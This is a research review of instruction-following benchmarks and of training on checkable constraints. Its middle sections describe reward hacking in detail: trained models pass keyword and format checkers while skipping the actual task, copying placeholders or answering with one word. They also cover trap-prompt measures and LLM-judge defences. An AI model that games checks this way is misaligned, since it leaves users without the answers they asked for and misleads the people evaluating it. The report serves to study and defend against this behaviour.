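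- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraints.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a value, so that "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words". If the constraint has no value to change, as with JSON, the task changes instead.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, screens the new prompts for errors. Its instructions include the code of the checking functions, so it can compare the requirements in a prompt with what the program will check. Dong and colleagues tested it on 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, and it caught all but three.

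Their measure is reliable@*k*. For a group of *k* versions of a prompt,

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* versions, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average over all groups. Suppose a model passes nine versions of the prompt about sleeping well but writes 600 words when the tenth asks for around 450. If it passes all ten prompts in a second group, it has passed 19 of 20 prompts, or 95%, but its reliable@10 is 50%.

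Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 of them proprietary. The table shows the most reliable proprietary model, the most reliable non-proprietary model, and the two models with the largest drops. In each middle column, a group counts as passed only if the model passes the original and all three versions of the type that column covers.

| Model | Original only (%) | With rephrasings (%) | With distractors (%) | With reconfigurations (%) | All ten (%) | Relative drop (%) |
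|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

Rephrasing lowered scores the least. The other two changes, adding a distractor and changing the task, can also make the prompt harder. A distractor gives the tested model one more constraint to follow, and the language model that wrote the new tasks was told that they should usually be more challenging.

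A system message that asked the model to serve a particular persona, such as a finance manager, lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One that told the model it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

### How much of the drop comes from the changes?

The drops of 18% and 62% compare how often a model passes one prompt with how often it passes all ten in a group, so they don't mean that models fail that many more of the altered prompts. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It actually passed all ten in 78.4%.

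Dong and colleagues' test of repeated attempts is a better comparison. Four models answered each original prompt ten times with random sampling. The last column shows how much of the drop appears even when the prompt stays the same.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Same prompt, all ten attempts (%) | Ten versions, all passed (%) | Share of the drop with an unchanged prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
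| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 52 |

For the three smaller models, more than half of the drop appears even when the prompt is unchanged, so the drop reflects general unreliability more than sensitivity to new wording. This share is approximate because the models answered the altered prompts without random sampling.

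IFEval++ also puts an upper limit on how much memorising the exact prompts could raise a score. A model that had memorised a prompt might pass the original and fail a rephrasing. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the originals, and passed both the original and one rephrasing in 93.3% of groups. It passed the original but failed the rephrasing in the remaining 2.6% of groups, or about 14, so memorised wording could have added at most about 2.6 points to its score. The limit for Llama-3.3-70B is 2.5 points. However, a model that had learned the underlying requests from contaminated data might pass the rephrasings too, and this test would not detect that.

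### Do larger models drop less?

Larger models usually have smaller drops, but so do models that score higher on the original prompts. Within Qwen3, the relative drop shrinks from 62% at 0.6B to 38% at 4B and 33% at 8B, while accuracy on the original prompts rises from 58.0% to 87.6%.

Comparing models with similar scores on the original prompts is more informative. Gemma 3 27B scores 84.3% on them and Qwen3-4B scores 85.2%, but Gemma passes all ten versions in 61.6% of groups and Qwen in 52.5%. Among the 26 open-weight models, Gemma ranks 17th on the original prompts and seventh on reliable@10. Gemma's larger size or Google's training may explain the difference.

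Training has a large effect. Llama-3.3-70B reaches 71.0% on reliable@10, while its predecessor of the same size, Llama-3.1-70B, reaches 57.1%. More parameters don't always help, since Qwen3-14B is more reliable than Qwen3-32B despite scoring lower on the original prompts.

### Can developers make models more reliable?

Dong and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. The first was to predict failures before the model writes anything, so that a user could choose a better wording. They measured each prediction method by the chance that it scores a prompt the model will follow higher than one it won't, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking Qwen3-8B for its confidence gave 0.55, and measuring how predictable the prompt's text was to the model gave 0.50. A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity reached 0.76, but it would still misjudge many prompts.

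As a second remedy, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 other altered versions of IFEval's prompts, paired with passing answers from Llama-3.3-70B. This raised Qwen's reliable@10 from about 35% to more than 45%. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered it slightly.

Dong and colleagues removed training prompts that exactly matched one in IFEval++, but the remaining prompts were still variations on the same 541 requests. A developer who screened training data only for exact matches could miss the same kind of contamination and raise a benchmark score without realising it.

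The third remedy was to use more computation on each answer. More reasoning usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Sampling several answers and using the checking program to pick one that passed worked best. With only three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B outscored Llama-3.3-70B's single attempt. The gains levelled off at about 12 samples. Sampling this way works only when a program can check the user's constraints, and it selects answers with the same code that grades them.

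### How much of the gain is general?

The best available estimate of how well scores carry over to new constraints comes from RLVR runs that included all of IFEval's constraint types in training and used IFBench only for testing. If the training taught only IFEval's types, IFBench scores should hardly change. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores from before and after training for three models.

| Model | IFEval, before and after (%) | Gain in log-odds | IFBench, before and after (%) | Gain in log-odds |
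|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO checkpoint | 81.1 to 92.2 | 1.0 | 25.5 to 44.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 to 89.1 | 1.0 | 31.3 to 45.9 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 to 74.5 | 0.6 | 16.7 to 44.6 | 1.4 |

On average, the models gained about as much on IFBench as on IFEval. Each gain is uncertain by 0.3 to 0.4, so the differences between models may be partly noise. Still, much of the improvement clearly carried over to constraint types outside IFEval.

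Some of IFBench's constraint types were not new to these models, however. IFTrain and IFBench both include the constraint that a keyword must be the *m*th word of the *n*th sentence. Other constraints are similar. The model must write one palindrome in IFTrain and ten in IFBench, and it must copy a span of characters in IFTrain and a span of words in IFBench. Some of the gain on IFBench therefore comes from practice on similar tasks. Training only on IFEval's 25 types would probably lead to less transfer.

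Goldstein and colleagues tested transfer to tasks that differ more from the training tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, their own set of document-writing tasks in which most of the reward depends on content, and then evaluated the trained models on five benchmarks. Two of these, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, use human-written instructions, many of which need an LLM judge to check compliance.

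| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set produced large gains only on the benchmarks that resemble it. LIFT-Train almost doubled the score on LIFT-Bench but raised the IFEval score by only 1.1 points, or about six prompts, even though the two benchmarks share several kinds of constraint. IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points and slightly lowered the scores on both broader tests.

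Transfer is better when the constraint types stay the same and only their scope changes. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on documents whose constraints applied to single sections, then tested it on constraints that applied to the whole document. It gained about 69% as much as a model trained on both kinds. When the training and test constraints were swapped, it gained 47% as much.

So most of the rise in IFEval scores comes from models obeying its kinds of constraint, even in wordings they have not seen. A substantial part of the improvement, perhaps more than half when the training is varied, extends to other constraints that a program can check. These experiments give almost no sign that it extends to the broader instructions people write. They also cover only small and medium-sized open-weight models. Developers of the leading models do not publish enough about their training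 for anyone to make the same estimate for those models.

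## Can a response pass the checker and fail the user?

A response can pass every check and still be useless, and training a model on the checks makes this more common.

Literal compliance means meeting the stated constraint as the checker tests it. Intent satisfaction means giving the user what they wanted, including what they left unsaid. Someone who asks for definitions of four musical terms, listed with "!?!?" instead of bullet points, obviously wants the definitions too, but the checker tests only for the separator. The table gives an example of each combination. Yoon and colleagues published the two model outputs about music, and the technology dialogue is from Guo and colleagues.

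| Check | User | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Satisfied | Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list, with "!?!?" as the bullet | Four one-line definitions, each after "!?!?" |
| Passed | Not satisfied | The same request | The four terms, each after "!?!?", with no definitions |
| Failed | Satisfied | Describe a product in exactly 50 words | A clear, accurate description in 48 words |
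| Failed | Not satisfied | Write a question-and-answer dialogue about technology in three lowercase bullet points, with a title in double angle brackets | Three bullets, one of which reads "bullet 2 - a concise question", and no title |

Whether the 48-word description is good enough depends on what it is for. Most readers of a catalogue would never notice that it is two words short, but a form that requires exactly 50 words would reject it. When another program reads the output, as often happens with JSON, literal compliance may be most of what the user wants.

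### When the checker fails a good answer

Checkers also reject answers that most users would accept. Vasileva audited about 56,000 failed checks from an earlier version of the benchmark in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* and found that roughly 10% were questionable. Two thirds of these came from notes that models added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", then break the rule by adding "I avoided the letter 'j'". Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on this constraint. The current version uses answer tags, which keep most of these notes out of the checked text.

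A checker can even pass the worse of two answers and fail the better one. One of Vasileva's prompts asks for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, but its sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed matching counts. The prompt didn't forbid repetition, but few people would want to read an essay that repeats its sentences this way.

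### What models learn from the checks

RLVR makes any response that passes the checker more likely, including shortcuts like Llama's. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by exploiting the check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt is a maths problem about how much a flower shop should cut its price per pot to maximise its daily profit. The response must also have at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". A few lines of algebra give a cut of 19.60 yuan and a profit of 10,404 yuan. The trained model didn't attempt the problem and instead printed the required words in bold, over and over. Such a response passes every check if it is long enough.

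No real customer would ask for this combination. The developers attached the constraints at random, so the only sensible purpose of the prompt is to get the mathematics problem solved, but the reward does not depend on whether the response solves it.

Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without their safeguards. When prompts asked for a title in double angle brackets, "i.e. `<<title>>`", the model often copied the placeholder instead of writing a title. Another prompt asked which basketball team plays in Plymouth, provided a passage about sport there that contained the answer, Plymouth Raiders, and required at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as "[author]". The model wrote a sentence full of placeholders, including "[team]" where the name should have been.

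Yoon and colleagues found this effect in all five model set-ups they tested in 2026, so these cases are probably not rare accidents. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each IFBench answer dealt with the underlying request, from 1 to 10. RLVR on constraints raised average compliance by 18 points but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, using no word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, correct explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, it answered "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

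The damage was greatest for constraints on individual words, where compliance also rose most. Answers to those prompts became much shorter, and a shorter text has fewer places to break a rule about every word.

Released models show signs of the same problem. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the checkpoint trained with RLVR complied more often than the one trained with only DPO, but gave worse answers. The RLVR training also covered other tasks, so training on constraints may not be the only cause. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question without a constraint, it gave a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success but the judges rated 2.00.

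### IFDecorator's trap prompts

Guo and colleagues built two defences against reward hacking into IFDecorator, the method that brought a 7B model almost level with a 72B model on IFEval. One measures the hacking and the other tries to prevent it.

To measure it, they wrote trap prompts, which they call "trip wires". Each invites a particular shortcut and comes with rules that recognise it. The rules cover four kinds:

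- copying a placeholder, such as `<<title>>` or `[name]`;
- filling a list with dummy entries;
- repeating something trivial to reach a count, such as "p p p";
- copying section markers without writing the sections.

The score is the Macro Hack Rate:

hack rate = (trap prompts whose response matches at least one listed shortcut) / (all trap prompts).

If a model took a shortcut on 15 of 100 trap prompts, its hack rate would be 15%, even if some responses contained several shortcuts. The trap prompts are not used in the reward. If they were, the model could learn to avoid the listed patterns while finding others, and the hack rate would fall without the behaviour improving.

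The rate covers only shortcuts that somebody thought of in advance. A one-word answer like "config" matches none of the four descriptions, so the true rate of reward hacking is probably higher.

When the reward used only program checks, the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct peaked at 65.74% during training. Penalizing drift from the starting model did not solve the problem. One model trained without the intent check, described below, would have looked like the best in the study if judged by IFEval alone. It scored 90.0%, higher than any model trained with the full method, but its hack rate was also high.

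### An intent check, and who does the checking

IFDecorator's second defence is IntentCheck, in which an LLM judge decides whether the response does what the instruction is for. The reward becomes

reward = 1 if the response passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise.

The judge receives the instruction without the constraints that programs check. It checks the response for missing parts, gaps in reasoning and safety problems, and for whether it suits the type of request. For example, an answer to a question must be complete, and a set of steps must be workable. Any failure results in a reward of zero, so the keyword-filled flower shop answer would get zero unless the judge made a serious mistake.

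Adding IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but the model still took a listed shortcut on about one trap prompt in 13.

IntentCheck is a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in most runs, so it brings back the errors that made researchers prefer programs. A model in training could also learn to write whatever IntentCheck rates highly. The trap prompts give researchers some protection against being misled by this, because fixed rules score them. A weaker 7B judge reduced hacking almost as much as the 32B one, perhaps because the shortcuts are so blatant.

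Some other evidence for better answers is less independent. The 7B model's score on WildBench, a test of realistic requests, rose from 18.32 to 30.72, but the grader was the same Qwen model that had supplied the training reward. The 7B model may have become more helpful or may have learned that grader's preferences.

### The cost to ordinary answers

Training on checkable constraints can also worsen a model's answers to ordinary requests. Pyatkin and colleagues found that RLVR on constraints lowered the score of Tülu 3 8B's DPO checkpoint from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, an LLM-judged test of such requests. The model mostly kept its knowledge and reasoning ability. Its score fell from 84.3 to 83.2 on school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 on a broad knowledge test, and did not change on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

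To fix this, they added a preference reward. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each response a score *S*. If *V* is the reward from the checking programs, the combined reward *F* is

- *F* = *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7;
- *F* = *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7;
- *F* = *V* if *V* ≤ 0.

They chose 7 because it is about the average score the reward model gives. A good answer that meets none of the constraints gets no bonus, so the model can't earn a reward by ignoring them.

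If each constraint is worth one point, the flower shop answer, a string of keywords that meets all four constraints but solves nothing, would score 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A good solution that misses one constraint would score higher, at 3 + 1 = 4, but one that misses two would score lower, at 2 + 1 = 3. The 1.5-point difference between a good solution and one that solves nothing is therefore worth more than one constraint but less than two.

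| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO checkpoint, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RLVR with program checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR with the combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The remaining 4.5-point gain on IFBench could be noise. The two runs also differed in length and in the number of answers sampled per prompt, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

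### Did the judge mark obedience down?

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts. On both benchmarks, it rated the original model's answers higher than those the model gave after RLVR. They conclude that the trained model follows constraints better but follows the general request less well.

GPT-4.1 saw the prompts with the constraints removed, so it could have taken points off responses for following them. A recipe that never repeats a word, or a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, looks strange to a judge that doesn't know the user asked for it. The grading prompt included an instruction to consider how well the response conformed to the constraints, although it listed none.

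Yoon and colleagues used the same grading prompt, so the objection applies to their quality scores too, but their results also help to test it. They looked separately at prompts where a model had met the constraints both before and after training. Since both answers comply, hiding the constraints from the grader should lower their scores about equally. Quality scores still fell by an average of 1.26 points after training. On prompts where training had turned a failure into a pass, they fell by 2.05 points. Meeting the constraints may account for part of the extra 0.8-point drop, or those prompts may simply be harder to answer well.

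AlpacaEval 2 is further evidence because its judge is given the same request as the model. The three broader benchmarks on which RLVR rarely helped are also evidence because their criteria include the constraints. On one of them, ComplexBench, the score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell in all five set-ups, including from 51.1 to 40.9 for the smallest model. The score for format and length, the category closest to the models' training, rose in four of the five.

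So the objection probably explains part of GPT-4.1's preference, but a real loss of quality remains after allowing for it. All of these quality scores come from LLM judges, though, so a test in which people see the full prompt and choose between the two answers would be more convincing.

### A bonus for plausible answers

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss of quality with Bayes' rule. The best response to a request with constraints is the one that maximises

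log p(constraints | response, request) + log p(response | request).

The first term is high when the response meets the constraints, and the second is high when the response would be a likely answer to the request without them. A checking program measures only the first, so RLVR can raise it while lowering the second. For example, "Config" meets the constraint, but hardly anyone would explain a function that way.

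The natural fix is to reward the second term as well, using the original model to estimate how likely each response is. But rewarding it directly let Qwen3-1.7B earn more reward through repetition, because repetitive text is very predictable. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihood of each answer, given the request alone and averaged per token, sets one end of the range. If *r* is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is usually

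- *r* if it is less likely than the range;
- *r* + 0.1 if it is within the range and meets at least one constraint;
- 0 if it is more likely than the range, which suggests padding or repetition.

Across the five set-ups, CALIF kept average quality about where it began, at 4.59, and raised IFBench compliance by 7.7 points, less than half the gain from plain RLVR. A penalty that held the model closer to its starting point worked less well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve Qwen3-1.7B's quality, compliance rose by less than 1 point, compared with 6.6 points under CALIF.

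For Tülu 3 8B, CALIF reached 29.8 on IFBench, almost the same as the combined reward's 30. Much of the higher score from program checks alone may therefore come from answers a user would reject. Both remedies may also be too cautious, and a better one might keep more of the gain.

### When the constraints can't all be met

Sometimes no response can satisfy the whole request. Vasileva tested 15 models on 444 prompts with constraints that provably can't be met together, such as never using the letter "e" but including the word "telephone". No response passed all its checks, but for some of the contradictions, responses met one constraint much more often than the other.

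| Contradiction | Constraint that usually survived | Constraint that models usually broke |
|---|---|---|
| Include given words, but avoid a letter they contain | Include the words (73–100%) | Avoid the letter (0–7%) |
| Use no digits, but include numbers or equations | Use no digits (84–91%) | Include numbers or equations (0–4%) |
| Alternate long and short sentences, but make each longer than the last | Alternate the lengths (56%) | Make each sentence longer (7%) |

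Models still favored required words over a letter ban when the prompt contained up to six other constraints. Vasileva infers that models have fixed priorities, such as keeping a concrete requirement over an abstract ban. But including "telephone" takes one decision and automatically breaks the letter ban, so a model trying to obey both instructions would produce the same result as one that deliberately chose the word.

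Only 55 of the 444 prompts force a choice between two directly contradictory constraints. On the other 389, where many constraints compete, models mostly followed the easy ones and broke the ones that require exact counting. They avoided a forbidden word 90 to 100% of the time but met an exact word count only 2 to 7% of the time. These failures look more like difficulty with counting than a deliberate choice about which constraints to break.

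These scores show which of the conflicting constraints the model followed, but whether it points out the conflict may matter more to the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding contradictions to 100 detailed writing requests. One request calls for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

Models could usually spot a conflict when asked to look for one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, on a test where always answering "yes" would score about 67%. When they were given only the request, they often answered without mentioning the conflict. GPT-4o did this 97.5% of the time when there were one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user most often, but still in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and explaining its own solution in 9%. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when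 there were more of them.

Models that answered without mentioning the conflict tended to follow the later constraint. The user would then receive a ten-sentence email and might not notice that it broke the earlier constraint. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

When told to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the requests with one conflict, but also on 40% of those with none. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 84% and 22%, respectively.

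If a prompt asks for an email of both five and ten sentences, a checking program would usually fail a reply that asks which length the user wants, because the reply is neither. Guessing would satisfy one of the two constraints. If such prompts got into RLVR with a reward for each constraint met, training would teach the model to guess instead of asking. Developers try to screen out contradictory prompts, which avoids this problem but also gives the model no practice in pointing out conflicts.

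## Do rising scores show that more capable models understand what people want?

Rising scores are weak evidence that models understand people better, because developers can raise the scores by training models on the constraints alone. More capable models also tend to do better on more direct tests of understanding, but less consistently.

The optimistic argument has three steps:

1. Larger and better-trained models obey checkable constraints more often.
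2. They do so because they understand better what people want.
3. Models that understand better what people want are safer.

The claim about obedience is mostly true. Post-training can add tens of points to a model's IFEval score, and increasing model size also helps, mainly below about 8 billion parameters. The claims about understanding and safety don't follow from this and need separate evidence.

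### What a passed check requires

A model has to understand part of a prompt to pass a check. To end an email with a given phrase, it must find the phrase and interpret "end" correctly. But the user has already spelled out the checkable part of the request, so that part leaves little to infer.

A model can also fail a check despite understanding the instruction. Many failures on word counts are near misses, in which the model evidently understood the request and miscounted. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes another cause. The researchers added identically worded constraints to prompts with and without a persona for the model to play, and the persona lowered compliance with some constraints more than others. They attribute this to tension between playing the role and following instructions strictly, and think the models still understood the constraints.

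Compliance can therefore change while understanding stays the same. The two might still rise together in practice, which is easier to test.

### Compliance against judged quality

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's quality ratings of IFBench answers with the answers' compliance for four existing models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Gemini model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Tülu 3 70B. The correlation was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B. They infer that Qwen tends to prioritize the constraint over the request.

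The two models are almost the same size, so the difference probably comes from training. The paper gives no coefficients, so the difference may also be small. As in the paper's training experiment, the judge had no access to the constraints, which may have distorted its ratings.

These correlations also compare different answers from the same model. They can't show whether models that comply more often give better answers overall.

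Training experiments address that question more directly. In *DecIF*, Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent requests with constraints, answer them, and filter out the bad answers. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 to 90,000 of the remaining examples. Scores on IFEval, Multi-IF and LiveBench's instruction-following tasks rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Scores on FollowBench, which relies partly on GPT-4o as a judge, kept rising.

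Hui and colleagues suspect overfitting to the tests that use fixed rules. The plateau can't be due to scores nearing IFEval's maximum, because the 8B model averaged only about 77% across the four metrics with 30,000 examples, the amount that gave the best overall balance.

Their other results show more clearly that the two kinds of score can diverge. All the models in this table started from Llama 3.1 8B.

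| Training data | Examples | IFEval, prompt-level strict (%) | FollowBench, prompt-level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraIF, an earlier synthetic dataset | 181,000 | 64.1 | 53.5 |
| Tülu 3's instruction-following data | 30,000 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| DecIF, written by Llama 3.1 70B | 30,000 | 71.7 | 49.3 |
| DecIF, written by GPT-4o | 30,000 | 69.7 | 50.4 |
| DecIF, written by Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 69.9 | 61.0 |

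The dataset with the highest IFEval score has the lowest FollowBench score, so someone who chose training data by IFEval alone would have picked the one that did worst on the broader test. Replacing Llama with Qwen3-32B as the writer raised the FollowBench score by almost 12 points and lowered the IFEval score by about 2.

The pattern is weaker with a different base model. When Hui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, UltraIF did worst of these datasets on both benchmarks. FollowBench is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because the user still states its judged constraints.

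### Stated wishes that a program can't check

Three newer benchmarks use more realistic requests. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a list of up to 20 criteria. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each response against the criteria, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 passed 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%, ahead of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.4%), Claude 4 Sonnet (63.8%) and GPT-4.1 (62.9%).

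Newer models do better on this benchmark too. The absolute scores are lower than they would be on typical requests, because the experts kept only prompts that had made a model fail. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, so the benchmark measures how well models carry out clear wishes and is weak evidence of how well they work out unclear ones. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-turn prompts but only about 73% of those that depended on an earlier conversation or a system prompt. The gap looks more like the model losing track of instructions than misunderstanding them.

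Developers can train for this kind of test as well. He et al. fine-tuned a judge model on human grades and used its judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning. Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF after this training.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 707 instructions from 50 real agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Code checks some constraints, GPT-4o checks others, and both check the rest. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. No model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions.

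Size made less difference than on IFEval. Llama 3.1 70B met 56.3% of the constraints and the 8B model met 53.6%. At prompt level, they scored 20.9% and 19.9%, a gap of 0.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.48 on IFEval. Each gap is uncertain by about 0.3, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Training aimed at constraints didn't obviously help either. Two 7B models that academic groups built for instruction following met 44.3% and 47.2% of the constraints, while an ordinary 7B model from Mistral met 46.8%.

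More encouragingly, GPT-4o met 80.8% of the constraints that were never stated and appeared only in examples of the desired output. It met 58.0% of those stated plainly and 35.1% of those that applied only under some condition. Copying the form of an example may be easy for a language model, but the user still gets something they wanted without asking for it.

The requests in these two benchmarks come from experts and developers. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 7,523 requests that ordinary users typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. A typical one asks for a 100-word summary of computer science suitable for a high school student. GPT-4o split each request into its constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether responses met them.

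The users' most common constraints concerned what to include, avoid or emphasise. Models did well on emphasis and did worst on length. The best of the 14 models met every constraint in about 70% of requests. Within each family, larger models did better, except that Llama 3.3 70B beat the older Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first and was also the judge, but three other judges ranked it first too on a sample of 500 requests.

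Models met about the same share of constraints no matter how many a request contained, which is not the case in most tests with artificial constraints. One likely reason is that people choose requirements that fit together.

WildIFEval provides some of the best evidence that IFEval scores reflect something broader. It ranks models much as IFEval does, with a Kendall's tau above 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But WildIFEval's rankings agree equally well with those from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the match with IFEval doesn't show that IFEval measures understanding in particular.

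All such scores depend partly on the choice of judge. *ComplexIF* (2026), which mixes format constraints with requirements on meaning over several turns, analyzes this effect.

### Needs that the user doesn't state

People leave a lot unsaid because they expect the listener to fill it in. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but each person would hear only one stereo channel, and the volume balance is set almost entirely to the right. A good assistant would also switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio switches to mono.

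The model can find all of this in the phone's settings. It passes a task only if it meets every requirement, including the unstated ones.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, with 48.3%. Scores for OpenAI's other models rose and fell between releases, with GPT-4.1 at 18.5%, GPT-5 at 44.9%, GPT-5.1 at 20.5% and GPT-5.2 at 33.7%. The margins of error are 5 to 7 points, so chance can't explain the drop after GPT-5. Extended thinking added only 1.4 points to GPT-5.2's score. In two open-weight families, the larger model scored 6 to 7 points higher than the smaller one, a gap about as large as the margins of error.

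The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. A common cause of failure was not looking around before acting, which may be carelessness rather than an inability to see what the user would want.

Three of the models also appear in Alibaba's comparison of leading models on IFEval and IFBench.

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | Implicit Intelligence (%) |
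|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 39.5 |

The models rank in the reverse order on unstated requirements compared with both constraint benchmarks. The differences in the last column are within the margin of error, and the settings may not match, so the reversal isn't evidence that the two abilities conflict. But a 17-point lead on IFBench didn't come with a visible lead in meeting unstated needs. The two abilities do rise together over a larger gap in capability. GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4.1 on both Implicit Intelligence and AdvancedIF.

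Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, measured this relation across 16 models, from a 1.7B model to GPT-5.5. They wrote 198 conversations in which a simulated user lets slip details that imply an unstated need. Each conversation tests the model at several points, and a GPT-5.4 judge grades the replies against criteria written in advance. There are three kinds of test:

- early on, the model should draw a useful conclusion from one detail, for example that an absent coordinator puts a deadline at risk;
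- later, it should combine several details;
- after the user says that the task is done, it should offer one more piece of specific help.

In an example of the last kind, the user is about to load a car for an event. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so the things needed first come out first, while a reply such as "Drive safe" fails.

Scores on the tests during the task correlated strongly with scores on six standard benchmarks, including IFEval, averaging 0.80 for tests with a single detail and 0.86 for tests with several. The average correlation was only 0.51 for tests of help after the task. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the tests of help after the task, at 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models scored below 20%. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B passed 72.9% of the single-detail tests but only 17.0% of those after the task.

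The high correlations only partly support the optimistic argument. The six standard benchmarks also correlate strongly with one another, and any two abilities will tend to correlate when the models range from tiny to state-of-the-art. The low correlation is also uncertain, because most models scored so close to zero on help after the task that there was little variation for another benchmark to predict.

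Harfi and colleagues call the weakness after the task a behavioural default rather than a limit on ability. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the grading criteria before it replied, and people preferred the new replies in 80% of 144 comparisons. This shows that the model can give such help when told to, but not that it would have noticed the need itself, because the criteria usually mention the detail that matters.

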